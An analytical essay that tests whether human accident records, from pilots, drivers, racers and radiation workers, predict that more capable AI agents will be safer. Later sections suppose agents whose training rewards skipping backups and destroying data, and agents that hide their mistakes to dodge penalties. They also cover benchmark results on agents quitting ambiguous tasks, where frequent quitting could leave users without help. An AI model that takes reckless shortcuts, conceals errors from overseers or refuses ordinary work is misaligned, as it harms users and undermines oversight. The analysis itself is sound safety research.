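Knecht rightly called this conclusion tentative. Some of the high-hour bands contained only one or two pilots, so a single accident could give one band a very high rate while the next had a rate of zero. He thought his predictions were fairly reliable only up to about 250 hours for pilots without an instrument rating and 500 for pilots with one. His method also treats all pilots as flying the same number of hours each year. If pilots with 2,000 hours fly more often than beginners, some of their apparent extra risk comes from spending more time in the air.

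The US Government Accountability Office met the same problem in *General Aviation Safety* (2012), because it had no data on accident-free pilots. The report found that about 44% of pilots in fatal accidents had flown the model of aeroplane they crashed for fewer than 100 hours. Whether this is evidence that unfamiliar aircraft are dangerous depends on how many pilots overall had so few hours in a given model. If about 40% did, the auditors pointed out, they would expect much the same figure even if those hours had no effect on accidents. The FAA did not collect the information needed to settle the question.

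The auditors also compared accidents with one another. Private pilots with under 100 hours in the aircraft model were a cause of 73% of their fatal accidents, compared with 76% for those with more hours. This comparison can't show whether experience reduces risk either. If experience halved both the accidents that pilots cause and the rest, for example by helping pilots survive engine failures, the percentage would stay the same even though the risk had halved.

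### Accidents per hour and per pilot

Knecht's sample can also be used to test the premise of the pilot argument, taking an instrument rating as the mark of a more qualified pilot. The accidents accumulated over 4.65 years, so the yearly rates are:

with the rating: 832 ÷ 4.65 ÷ 7,805,950 ≈ 2.3 accidents per 100,000 hours

without it: 1,036 ÷ 4.65 ÷ 2,630,452 ≈ 8.5 accidents per 100,000 hours

The less qualified pilots had about 3.7 times as many serious or fatal accidents per hour as the more qualified pilots, so the premise is true on these figures.

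Counting accidents per pilot instead of per hour reverses the order. About 2.9% of the instrument-rated pilots had an accident during the period, compared with 2.6% of the others. The instrument-rated pilots each flew roughly 275 hours a year, compared with about 67 for the others, so their extra flying slightly outweighed their lower hourly rate. A passenger boarding one flight should care about the rate per hour, while an insurer selling the pilot a yearly policy should care about the rate per pilot.

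The flight-hour estimates are the weakest part of the calculation. Knecht estimated each pilot's annual hours by doubling what the pilot had reported for the past six months. This would overstate the hours of someone who flies mostly in summer and reports in the autumn.

Professional pilots may cause a larger error. In his earlier paper, Knecht noted that total flight hours include commercial flying, which is much safer. General aviation's fatal accident rate is about 40 times that of the large passenger airlines. If the six-month reports also include commercial hours, the calculation counts time when the pilots couldn't have had a general aviation accident. This would make instrument-rated pilots look safer in small aircraft than they are, since airline pilots must hold the rating.

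Commercial flying would have to make up about 73% of the instrument-rated pilots' hours to explain the whole 3.7-fold difference, assuming the other group did none. That seems high, because half of these pilots had fewer than about 824 hours in total, and GAO gives 1,500 as the minimum for an airline transport licence. But a minority of busy professionals could have flown a large share of the hours, so the real difference may be much smaller.

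The size of the rates is at least plausible. The two groups together had about 3.9 serious or fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. The AOPA Air Safety Foundation's *2005 Nall Report* gives national rates for 2004 of 6.2 total accidents and 1.2 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, and the rate for serious and fatal accidents together should lie between these.

The national rates also depend on estimated hours. The FAA estimates these by asking aircraft owners how much their aircraft flew in the previous year, and from 2004 to 2010 fewer than half of them replied. It first asked owners for their 2011 hours in August 2012. GAO concluded that the estimates might be too imprecise to track small changes, such as the 10% cut in the fatal accident rate that the FAA aimed to achieve in ten years. An error large enough to hide a 10% change would matter much less for a 3.7-fold difference.

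### What to divide by

Hours and miles are only proxies for exposure, because some are more dangerous than others. Take-offs and landings are among the riskier parts of a flight, so a pilot who makes many short trips runs more risk per hour than one who makes a few long ones. The type of flying matters even more. GAO found that amateur-built aeroplanes accounted for 4% of estimated flight hours but 21% of fatal accidents, while corporate flights, which have professional crews, accounted for 14% of hours and about 1% of fatal accidents. The fatal accident rate per hour was therefore roughly seventy times higher for amateur-built aeroplanes than for corporate flights. An increase in corporate flying could lower the overall accident rate even if nobody flew more safely.

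Road researchers use the term *low-mileage bias* for a similar problem, in which people who drive little tend to have more crashes per mile. *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers* (Rolison and Moutari, 2017) cites a study in which low-mileage drivers crashed six times as often per mile as high-mileage drivers. Some people may drive little because their eyesight or memory is failing, but the pattern appears at every age. Another explanation is that high-mileage drivers do much of their driving on motorways, while low-mileage drivers spend more of their time in towns, where there are more junctions.

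Rolison and Moutari tested whether this could explain the high crash rates of older drivers. They proposed a measure called *risk-exposure density*:

density = (minutes driven per year ÷ miles driven per year) × trips per year

It is high for people who make many slow trips, which the researchers took as a sign of town driving. They then used four measures of exposure to compare the fatal crash risk of US drivers aged 70 or over with that of drivers in their sixties. A ratio of 1 would mean equal risk.

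| Exposure measured by | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 1.73 | 2.08 |
| Minutes | 1.44 | 1.64 |
| Trips | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| Risk-exposure density | 1.09 | 1.22 |

Every row of the table uses the same drivers and deaths. Men of 70 or over drove about a quarter fewer miles than men in their sixties but made almost as many trips, so dividing by miles made them look much worse. But the new measure gives a driver the same density if he doubles the length of every trip at the same speed, even though he spends twice as long on the road. The table is therefore better evidence that the choice of measure matters than that the last row uses the right measure.

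Counting crashes per driver can reverse the low-mileage pattern, just as counting per pilot reversed the order in Knecht's sample. In *Baseline Driving Mileage Predicts State-Reported Crashes Across 5 Years*, Tian, Freed and Ross (2019) followed 519 healthy drivers aged 65 to 90 and found that those with high mileage had more at-fault crashes than those with low mileage.

The pilot argument switches its unit of exposure from hours to tasks, which vary in length. Suppose an old agent does tasks of 10 actions each and has one accident per 1,000 tasks, while a more capable one does tasks of 100 actions each and has two accidents per 1,000 tasks. Accidents per task have doubled, but accidents per action have fallen fivefold, from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000. Someone could accurately cite this record to argue either that agents are getting safer or that they are getting more dangerous. A forecaster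 can avoid this confusion by choosing the unit before looking at the results, and by choosing one that users can multiply by the amount of work they plan to give the agent.

### Who is left in the record

Even with perfect data on hours, Knecht's comparison would not show that qualifying to fly on instruments makes a pilot safer, because the two groups may have differed before the training began.

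Licensing removes some pilots. Candidates usually have to pass a written test, a flight test and an oral examination, and the minimum experience rises from 40 hours for a private licence to 250 for a commercial one. Good results among licence holders could come from the training or from the failure of weaker candidates. Pilots also select themselves, since those who spend money and weekends on an optional rating may already have been unusually careful. Their move to the rated group makes the unrated group look worse. Finally, *attrition* removes pilots who die, lose their licences or give up after a bad fright.

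Epidemiologists call a similar pattern the *healthy worker effect*. Employed people have lower rates of illness and death than the general population, because healthy people are more likely to get jobs and keep them. *Quantification of the healthy worker effect*, a study of Danish electricians, traces this observation to 1885.

The effect can be large. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects*, studied 93,918 South Koreans who worked with medical X-rays and similar equipment. Men in the group died at 44% of the national rate for their age, and women at 53%. This is partly because the workers were healthier than average when they started, which is called the *hire effect*.

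Researchers can remove the hire effect by comparing workers with one another, but a *survivor effect* remains. Workers who become ill tend to leave and so stop accumulating radiation. The workers with the largest doses therefore include many who stayed because they were healthy, which can hide harm from the radiation.

In a conventional analysis, exposed men had 1.26 times the death rate of unexposed men, a difference that could be due to chance. When Lee and colleagues used a method that allows for people leaving work, the ratio rose to 2.55. For women, the ratio fell from 2.12 to 0.72, though with wide margins of error. So a forecaster who suspects that people leaving work has biased a record can't safely guess which way to correct it.

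Something similar may happen with ageing pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study, done for Europe's aviation regulator, of pilots grounded for medical reasons. The rate of grounding was highest at ages 51 to 60 and slightly lower after 60. The researchers thought the rate might have fallen because medical checks and pilots' own decisions to retire left the fitter ones in the workforce.

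### A group that gets safer without learning

Attrition alone can produce an accident record that looks like learning. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new pilots, half are careful and have a 1% chance each year of a career-ending accident, and half are reckless and have a 10% chance. None of them ever improves, and none leaves for any other reason.

In the first year, the careful pilots have 5 accidents and the reckless ones 50, so the group's rate is 5.5%. After *t* years, 500 × 0.99^*t* careful pilots and 500 × 0.9^*t* reckless ones are still flying.

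| Years completed | Careful pilots left | Reckless pilots left | Accident rate in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 452 | 174 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 409 | 61 | 2.2% |

Every pilot in the example stays exactly as dangerous as on the first day, yet a plot of accident rate against experience would show a fall of about 60% over twenty years in the job. Someone looking at that plot might wrongly credit good judgement built up over a long career.

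Real pilots surely do learn, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall comes from learning. Following the same pilots over time doesn't show this in our example. An accident would have ended a pilot's career, so everyone still flying after twenty years has had no accidents at any stage, and there is no improvement to measure. Researchers would need data on events that don't end a pilot's career, such as minor incidents. Those data are poor for US general aviation because pilots don't have to report minor incidents, and GAO left them out of its study for that reason.

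Forecasts about agents depend a great deal on why accident rates fall with experience, even though a passenger is better off with a veteran than a novice whatever the cause. If the fall comes from learning, agents might show it too, provided they learn from similar events. If it comes from reckless people dropping out, agents will show it only if something removes the reckless ones.

### How developers select agents

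The process that removes reckless pilots is crude but accurate, because it tests them on actual flying. An AI agent instead reaches its users through training, tests and a decision to release it.

Outcome-based training selects behaviour by its score, which can favour recklessness. Suppose an agent that always makes a backup finishes 90% of its tasks within the time limit. One that skips the backup finishes 95%, but also destroys a customer's data once in every 1,000 tasks. If the score treats destroyed data as one more failed task, the destroyed data lowers the second agent's score by only a tenth of a percentage point, so it still scores well above the first. Training would then spread recklessness, whereas among the imaginary pilots it gradually disappeared. Developers can prevent this by penalising the damage heavily, but they have to detect it first.

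Tests before release can reject a reckless version, as a flight examiner can fail a candidate, but they cover only the situations their designers thought of. Choosing the version with the best result also makes that result misleading. Suppose a developer builds five versions, each of which causes an accident in 1% of tasks, and tries each on 100 test tasks. Each version has a 37% chance of finishing without an accident, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one of them will. The developer would then probably release a version that has a perfect test record but is no safer than the other four.

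The decision to release a version also determines which accidents outsiders can count. If a company withholds its worst versions, the public record will make agents in general look safer than they are, much as the hire effect makes work look healthy. A withheld version can still cause accidents inside the company. Anthropic's few dozen significant incidents with Claude Mythos Preview, for example, happened during internal use.

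Copies of one agent version share the same habits, so they are more like a workforce made up entirely of careful pilots or entirely of reckless ones. After release, a serious accident may lead the developer to withdraw or retrain the whole version rather than remove a single agent. That can suddenly change the accident rate for everyone who uses the version.

### Records that expire

A pilot's record of ten years' safe flying is still relevant the next day because she has changed little overnight. It can become less relevant if she moves to an unfamiliar type of aeroplane, but she will keep most of her habits. A new version of an AI agent may behave differently from the old one even if it has the same name. Retraining can remove one fault and introduce another, and people may not know which habits have changed until the new version is in use.

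A developer can also create a new risk without retraining the agent. An agent that has only drafted emails has never had the chance to send one to the wrong person, so once it can send them, its clean record is no evidence about that kind of mistake.

An earlier version's accident record is a better starting point than any pilot's, but it can stop applying when the agent changes. Developers can check whether it still applies by giving both versions the same risky tasks, including those the old one failed. If the two behave alike, the old record probably still carries some information. If the new version fails less often on those tasks but fails on others that the old one handled well, combining the two records would hide the change.

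### Whether minor accidents predict catastrophes

Catastrophes are rare, so people often count smaller accidents instead. The best-known justification comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he proposed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle, and many have inferred that reducing the accidents at the bottom will reduce those at the top in proportion.

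Heinrich's exact ratio has little support. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer and one of Heinrich's main critics, pointed out that nobody has been able to check it, because the original records seem to be lost. Any such ratio also depends on what people record. In 2004, US general aviation had 290 fatal accidents and 1,123 non-fatal ones, a ratio of less than four non-fatal to one fatal. A main reason this is so far from Heinrich's figures is that the official definition of an aviation accident requires death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, which excludes most minor mishaps. Where reporting is optional, a fall in recorded minor accidents may only mean that people have stopped reporting them.

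A more basic problem with inferring the top of the triangle from the bottom is that minor and severe accidents can have different causes. Heinrich was writing about *similar* accidents. If a worker keeps slipping on the same oily step, he will usually get up unhurt but may one day break his neck. Cleaning the step prevents both outcomes, but it does nothing to prevent an explosion. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for a sign that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

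Suppose an agent has 300 harmless errors, 29 minor accidents and one major accident in a year, and its successor has 30 harmless errors and 3 minor accidents. Someone who trusted the triangle would expect major accidents to fall by 90% too. That is reasonable if major accidents have the same cause as the less serious events. For example, an agent that deletes files without checking their contents will usually delete something worthless, but occasionally a company's only copy of its accounts. If most of the less serious events were misread dates, the improvement gives no reason to expect the successor to delete the accounts less often.

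Counting only the worst outcomes causes different errors. A count of deaths combines the chance of an accident with the chance of dying in it. Rolison and Moutari suggest that the small extra risk remaining among older drivers may reflect their frailty in a crash more than a greater tendency to crash. Selection can also affect mild and severe outcomes by different amounts. Men in the South Korean study developed cancer at 90% of the national rate but died of it at 58%, so counting only deaths would greatly overstate how much less often they developed the disease. For agents, severity may depend mainly on what they have permission to change. The same mistaken command does far more damage in a hospital's records than in a test folder.

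### Records with no accidents

An agent's record will usually contain none of the worst accidents. Statisticians can interpret this with the *rule of three*. If an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/*n*.

The rule follows from asking how high the probability *p* could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives

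(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*

An agent that has done 1,000 tasks without a catastrophe could therefore still cause one in every 333 tasks. After a million clean tasks, the limit is 3 in a million, which allows up to 30 catastrophes a day if users run ten million tasks a day. The agent would need 30 million clean tasks to bring the limit down to one in ten million. The limit is an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower, but the clean record alone can't establish that.

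The rule also works for periods of time. According to GAO, US corporate aeroplanes had no fatal accidents from 2008 through 2011. If the amount of flying and the underlying risk stay the same, that record is compatible with an average of up to three fatal accidents every four years. Corporate flights did have fatal accidents over a longer period, accounting for about 1% of fatal accidents from 1999 to 2010.

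The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed an accident, that future tasks will resemble past ones, and that nobody chose the record because it was clean. The developer with five versions violates the last assumption. If each version caused accidents in 3% of tasks, any given version would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 tests without an accident, as the rule implies, but the chance that at least one of the five would do so is about 22%.

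When an agent is replaced by a new version, we can no longer assume that the risk stays constant. Suppose the old version had one accident in a million tasks, and the new one has completed 20,000 tasks without any. Combining the records gives about one accident per million tasks, but almost all of that evidence comes from an agent no longer in use. The new version's record alone gives an upper limit on its accident rate of 1.5 per 10,000 tasks, which is 150 times the old rate. The new version would have to complete three million tasks without an accident to bring that limit down to one in a million, and the developer may replace it before then.

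## Testing incentives: who is harmed and who sets the difficulty

In Knecht's sample, pilots with an instrument rating had far fewer serious accidents per hour than pilots without one. The instrument-rated pilots could also turn back when the weather got worse, and they were aboard when they crashed. An agent might match their skill but take more risks because it chooses a more dangerous way to do a task or loses nothing when someone else is hurt.

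### What a driver can do and what a driver does

The traffic researcher Leonard Evans (2004), in *Driver behavior*, distinguishes a driver's *performance*, what the driver can do, from *behaviour*, what the driver does. Reaction time and the ability to judge speed are part of performance, while the choice of speed is part of behaviour. Researchers can measure performance in a simulator or on a test track, but they know less about behaviour because it occurs in normal driving.

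Tests of an agent's ability have the same limit. A high score on programming problems is evidence that the agent can write good code, but not that it will make a backup when nobody asks for one.

The distinction matters most in a *self-paced task*, one whose difficulty the performer chooses. The phrase comes from a 1976 book by Näätänen and Summala, according to Science Serving Society, a website that hosts Evans's earlier work. A driver who becomes more skilled can keep to her old speed and have more room for error, or she can drive faster, overtake in smaller gaps or talk on the phone. Evans quotes a sea captain's remark that the best sailors use their judgement to avoid situations that would require their skill. But a driver who has just learned to control a skid may look for chances to use that skill.

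A small increase in speed can use up a large gain in skill. Evans describes a rule that researchers fitted to Swedish roads before and after changes in the speed limit:

crash rate after ÷ crash rate before = (average speed after ÷ average speed before)^*P*

*P* is about 2 for all crashes, 3 for those causing serious injury and 4 for fatal ones. The rule predicts a 32% fall in the death rate on American rural interstates in 1974, when a new national limit of 55 mph cut the average speed from 63.4 to 57.6 mph. The actual fall was 34%.

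Suppose extra skill halves a driver's risk at any given speed, and she then drives 19% faster:

all crashes: 0.5 × 1.19² ≈ 0.71

fatal crashes: 0.5 × 1.19⁴ ≈ 1.00

She has 29% fewer crashes than before, but her risk of a fatal crash hasn't changed. The Swedish rule describes average traffic, so it is only a rough guide to one driver. Evans also reports a study of individual cars in Adelaide, where the risk of a crash causing injury roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the 60 km/h limit. That suggests an even smaller increase in speed could cancel the benefit of her skill, though drivers who speed may also be less safe in other ways.

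Users usually choose an agent's task, but the agent often chooses how to do it. It can guess what an ambiguous instruction means or ask the user, and it can run a command on the original data or test it on a copy first. These choices resemble a driver's choice of speed, because the riskier option saves time and usually does no harm.

### Racing drivers and bus drivers

Racing drivers' records on ordinary roads suggest that skill is not enough to make people safe. *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers* (Williams and O'Neill, 1974) compared people in Florida, New York and Texas who held a national competition licence from the Sports Car Club of America with other drivers of the same age and sex. The comparisons covered crashes, speeding violations, other moving violations and non-moving violations. The racing drivers did worse in all 12 comparisons, mostly by a considerable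 amount.

These are yearly rates per driver, and the instrument-rated pilots also looked slightly worse than other pilots when counted that way. The racing drivers said they drove more miles than the comparison group, which would explain some of the difference, but according to Evans, further analysis showed that it didn't explain all of it.

The study can't show that skill made these drivers more dangerous, because they chose to take up racing and weren't assigned to it at random. People who enjoy taking risks may be more likely to apply for a racing licence, and without the training they might have crashed even more often. Evans finds this improbable but accepts that the data can't rule it out. Researchers could separate the two explanations by offering race training to a random half of applicants and comparing their later records with those of the other half.

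The study does show that a group of highly skilled drivers can have more crashes than average. Williams and O'Neill cautioned regulators against assuming that advanced crash-avoidance courses would reduce crashes. They also doubted the value of a "Master Driver's License", which the US road safety agency was then considering.

Bus and tram drivers in Helsinki had to keep to a timetable, so they couldn't use extra skill to go faster. Evans reports a strong correlation between their crash rates and their results on a series of performance tests, with better performers having fewer crashes. Their crash rates were also stable over long periods between 1947 and 1973. He expects skill to reduce accidents among airline pilots too, because they also work in a regulated setting. But he knows of no convincing evidence that performance tests predict crashes among ordinary drivers, except for older people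 whose abilities are declining.

The stability of the Helsinki crash rates is weaker evidence than the test results. *Accident proneness of bus drivers; controlling for exposure* points out that drivers' accident records can be stable because their exposure is stable. For example, one driver might have the busiest route every year. Stable exposure wouldn't explain why the drivers with poor test results crashed more, unless they also tended to get the harder routes.

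### Spending safety on speed

The racing drivers and the Helsinki drivers differed in many ways besides who set their pace. Researchers can make a cleaner comparison by changing the car instead of the driver. Better brakes, like greater skill, help a driver avoid crashes, but she can also use them to go faster. *Risk compensation* is the tendency to take more risks when each one becomes less dangerous.

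The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths in the United States would be 20% higher without legally required car safety devices. Peltzman argued that drivers had offset almost all of this benefit by driving more aggressively. Some of his data suggested that the devices had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

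LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter, shows how drivers could cancel the whole benefit. The driver chooses an accident risk *x* between 0 and 1. In return she gets "driving intensity", such as speed and quick overtaking, equal to *S* × *x*, where *S* measures how safe the car is. In the simplest version, her satisfaction is

(1 − *x*) × *S* × *x*

This is greatest at *x* = ½, whatever the value of *S*. (The chapter uses an unrealistically high risk to make its graphs readable.) If *S* doubles, she doubles her driving intensity and her risk stays at 50%. An engineer who expected her to drive as before would have predicted a fall to 25%. If *S* stands for skill, the accident risk of the driver in this model doesn't depend on her skill. Drivers with other preferences would keep some of the extra safety, and only data can show how much.

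Evans proposed a way to measure this in *User responses to changes in traffic systems* (1991):

actual safety gain = (1 + *f*) × expected safety gain

The expected gain is what engineers would predict if nobody changed their behaviour. If *f* is 0, people behave as before. If it is −1, their change in behaviour cancels the whole gain, and below −1 the safety measure does harm. Evans avoids the term "risk compensation" because it assumes an explanation for the change in behaviour.

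His examples cover a wide range. For laws requiring seat belts, he put *f* between −0.1 and 0.2, so drivers cancelled little or none of the benefit. In an experiment on a closed road, drivers in stationary cars judged when it was too late to cross in front of an approaching car. Extra engine power gave them half a second more to spare, and they used 0.37 seconds of it by accepting smaller gaps, which corresponds to an *f* of about −0.74. In one large American study, painted pedestrian crossings seem to have made crossing more dangerous. Relative to the number of people crossing, drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians there as at unpainted crossings, perhaps because the paint made pedestrians feel too secure.

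Drivers may respond less to seat belts than to engine power because belts are useful only in a crash, while drivers can use extra power at every junction. Skill is more like engine power because drivers can also use it in ordinary driving.

### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can keep steering while braking hard. They performed very well on test tracks, and one German analysis of past crashes predicted that fitting them to every car would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes.

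Researchers in Munich then tested the brakes in normal use by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without them, which avoided the selection problem in the racing study. In accident data from 1981 to 1983, the two groups had about the same number of crashes overall. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* lists several ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. However, Evans notes that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so total harm probably fell, though by less than engineers had expected.

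Later American figures also show a mixed effect. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, found in a 2009 analysis of crashes from 1995 to 2007 that antilock brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. They reduced non-fatal crashes by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks, according to Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009). But fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%. Trailer/Body Builders' *ABS Doesn’t Reduce Fatalities, NHTSA Report Says* adds that this increase had been 28% in the early years of the technology, and was 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads.

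It isn't clear that drivers were taking more risks. They may have used unfamiliar brakes badly, or steered off the road in an emergency because their wheels no longer locked. NHTSA also lent people six cars fitted with recording equipment, for a month with antilock brakes and a month without, and found no significant difference in how they drove. With only six cars, the experiment could have missed a small change, but the result is a reason not to attribute the whole pattern to risk compensation.

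### What professional racers do with safer cars

Most tests of risk compensation have found it, but mainly in national or state totals, where many other things change at once (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006). NASCAR stock car racing offers better conditions for a test. The economist Russell Sobel said his data showed the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather, with only the safety of the cars changing (*Scientists study NASCAR safety rules*, 2007).

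Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) gives the size of the effect: a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, in races from 1972 to 1993. If injuries per crash fall by 10% and crashes rise by 2%, total injuries still fall by about 8%:

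0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918

The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014) describes a later study by Andrew Maness of 662 races from 1994 to 2013. He found that recklessness rose by up to 3.8% for each 10% improvement in safety, which would still leave most of the safety benefit. Formula 1 drivers may have offset the full benefit of safety changes between 1963 and 1973. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that these changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

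These results count against both the pilot argument's assumption that people use extra ability only to avoid accidents and the opposite claim that they always cancel out its safety benefit by taking more risks. If skilled agents behaved like Sobel and Nesbit's drivers, they would have slightly more accidents per task but do less harm overall.

### Collisions between rivals

Formula 1 drivers are among the most skilled in the world, and a crash can kill them, yet two drivers sometimes collide because neither will give way. Piezunka, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Escalation of competition into conflict in competitive networks of Formula One drivers*, studied which pairs are most likely to do this, using data on 355 drivers in 732 races from 1970 to 2014. They counted 506 collisions between two drivers that ended the race for at least one of them.

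The researchers measured how similar each pair of drivers' results had been that season, meaning how far the two had beaten and lost to the same opponents. They expected more collisions between similar drivers, because neither has a clear reason to defer to the other. In a simple comparison, the odds that a pair ever collided were more than ten times higher for the most similar pairs than for the least similar.

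Similar drivers also tend to race close together, which gives them more chances to collide. The researchers therefore adjusted for starting position, as well as championship points and official rank, and the association remained. It also remained when they compared each pair with itself at different times, so a few permanently aggressive drivers can't explain it.

The association appeared only among drivers with more points, and only in good weather. Piezunka and colleagues think drivers stop competing for status in dangerous weather because they have to concentrate on staying alive. That fits the idea that people are more careful when they have more to lose. But if few races took place in bad weather, the study may have had too little data to detect an effect in those races.

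Such collisions were still rare, occurring in about 0.26% of the 193,395 cases in which two drivers entered the same race. Agents may have nothing like a racing driver's concern for status, so this mechanism is a poor basis for forecasting their accidents. The study is more useful as a counterexample to the claim that very high competence is enough to make someone careful.

### Who pays for the harm

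The economist Armen Alchian suggested that drivers would be much more careful if every steering wheel had a spear pointing at the driver's heart. A pilot is in a similar position, because a crash that kills the passengers will probably kill the pilot too. A surgeon's mistake can kill a patient without injuring the surgeon, though the surgeon might still suffer distress or lose a licence or reputation. An AI agent faces no such loss when it destroys a company's records. Its reason to avoid the harm comes from training, so the strength of that reason depends on what the training penalised.

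Some evidence suggests that people drive less safely when others bear the cost. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used records from US states between 1970 and 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory or changed who had to pay after an accident. They found that insurance led to more traffic deaths. The harm can also shift to other people, as Peltzman suspected it had to pedestrians. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk.

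A simple calculation shows how different losses can lead equally skilled performers to different choices. Suppose a task is worth a reward of 1. A shortcut adds 0.05 to the expected reward but harms someone once in every 1,000 uses. Someone who considers only their own payoff will take the shortcut if

extra reward > chance of harm × chance of detection × own loss

All the figures in the table are invented.

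| | Own loss | Share of harm detected | Expected loss per shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1,000 | All | 1 | Declines |
| Surgeon | 200 | Half | 0.1 | Declines |
| Agent | 10 | Half | 0.005 | Accepts |

The pilot's expected loss from the shortcut is twenty times the gain, while the agent's is only a tenth of the gain. Outcome-based training will favour the shortcut even if the agent never calculates this. To reverse the result, developers would have to raise the penalty above 100, or above 50 if they detected every case of harm.

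The same formula shows how greater skill can cause more accidents. Suppose a performer would certainly be caught and would then lose 100. At first the shortcut has an expected loss of 0.1, which is more than the 0.05 it adds, so the performer declines it. If the performer becomes four times better at using the shortcut safely, so that it does harm only once in 4,000 uses, the expected loss falls to 0.025 and the performer starts using it. Accidents from the shortcut rise from none to one in every 4,000 tasks. A performer who would lose 1,000 would still decline, because the expected loss would be 0.25.

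Private pilots can often choose when and where to fly, yet Knecht's more qualified pilots had fewer accidents per hour. This may be partly because the shortcuts that their skill made safer could still kill them, though selection and commercial flying could also explain the figures. A forecaster who applies the fall in pilots' accident rate to agents therefore needs to know whether the agents' training penalises harm heavily enough to have a similar effect.

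### Training agents to be careful

Someone defending the pilot argument could reply that developers can choose the penalty. A developer can penalise an agent by 1,000 or 10,000 for destroying data, whereas a hospital can't make surgeons share their patients' risk of death. An agent may also have learned some caution from the human writing it trained on. If Anthropic is right that Claude Mythos Preview rarely acted recklessly, developers can already make agents quite cautious.

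A large penalty works only if the harm occurs in training. If an agent uses the shortcut 500 times in training and developers detect half of the harm, there is about a 78% chance that they will never apply the penalty, however large it is. Developers can address this by building simulated tasks in which the shortcut fails more often, but only if they have thought of that shortcut.

Penalizing an agent for harm can also train it to hide its mistakes. With a penalty of 1,000 and half of the harm detected, the shortcut has an expected penalty of 0.5, and the agent should decline it. If the agent hides its mistakes and developers detect only 4% of them, the expected penalty falls to 0.04 and the shortcut is worth taking again. The agent could therefore improve its score by becoming either more careful or more secretive. To prevent this, developers have to reward honest reports of mistakes or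 check for harm in ways the agent can't influence.

Another way to make agents safer is to let them decline. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this on 12 language models in 144 scenarios. They used ToolEmu, a test environment where a language model imitates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks, so mistakes do no real damage. The instructions are harmless but leave out something important. In one example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery without saying which Alice Smith.

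The researchers gave each model three versions of its instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 (worst) to 3 (best). The table compares the first and third versions.

| Model | Safety, quitting not mentioned | Safety, told when to quit | Tasks quit | Change in helpfulness |
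|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% | +0.03 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.78 | 1.18 | 25% | −0.03 |

Safety rose by 0.40 on average, with almost no loss of helpfulness. This supports the reply, since a few added sentences made some agents much safer without retraining. But the six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six openly available ones gained only about 0.15 in safety.

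Only allowing agents to quit had less effect. Safety rose by 0.17 on average, and GPT-5 quit fewer than 1% of tasks. Bonagiri and colleagues describe this as a "compulsion to act". Pilots don't need such a reminder to consider turning back, though an airline's schedule may discourage them from doing so.

The helpfulness figures probably understate how much helpfulness is lost when an agent quits. The scenarios were designed to go wrong, so an agent that quit often gave up little of value. On ordinary tasks, an agent that quits whenever it can't rule out harm could be nearly useless, and users might then remove the instruction. The scores also come from a language model judging imaginary events, and all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

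Every model faced the same scenarios, so the study also gives a rough check of whether more capable models are safer when someone else sets the task. GPT-5 had the best safety score when quitting wasn't mentioned, as we would expect from the pilot argument. But the larger of two Qwen 3 models scored 0.49 and the smaller 0.88, and Llama 3.1 scored 0.33 with 70 billion parameters and 0.45 with 8 billion. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but they don't show a consistent relationship between capability and safety.

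### Scoring the pilot argument

A forecaster can test any human record for incentives by asking four questions, first about the humans and then about the agents.

| Question | What counts as a pass | Result for the pilot argument |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence measure behaviour or only performance? | Both records count accidents in normal use | Pass for pilots; fail for agents if "more capable" rests only on ability tests |
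| Who sets the difficulty during the task? | Rules or permissions limit both groups, or more capable agents take no extra risks when free to | Pass for airline pilots; fail for agents free to choose their methods, unless tests show restraint |
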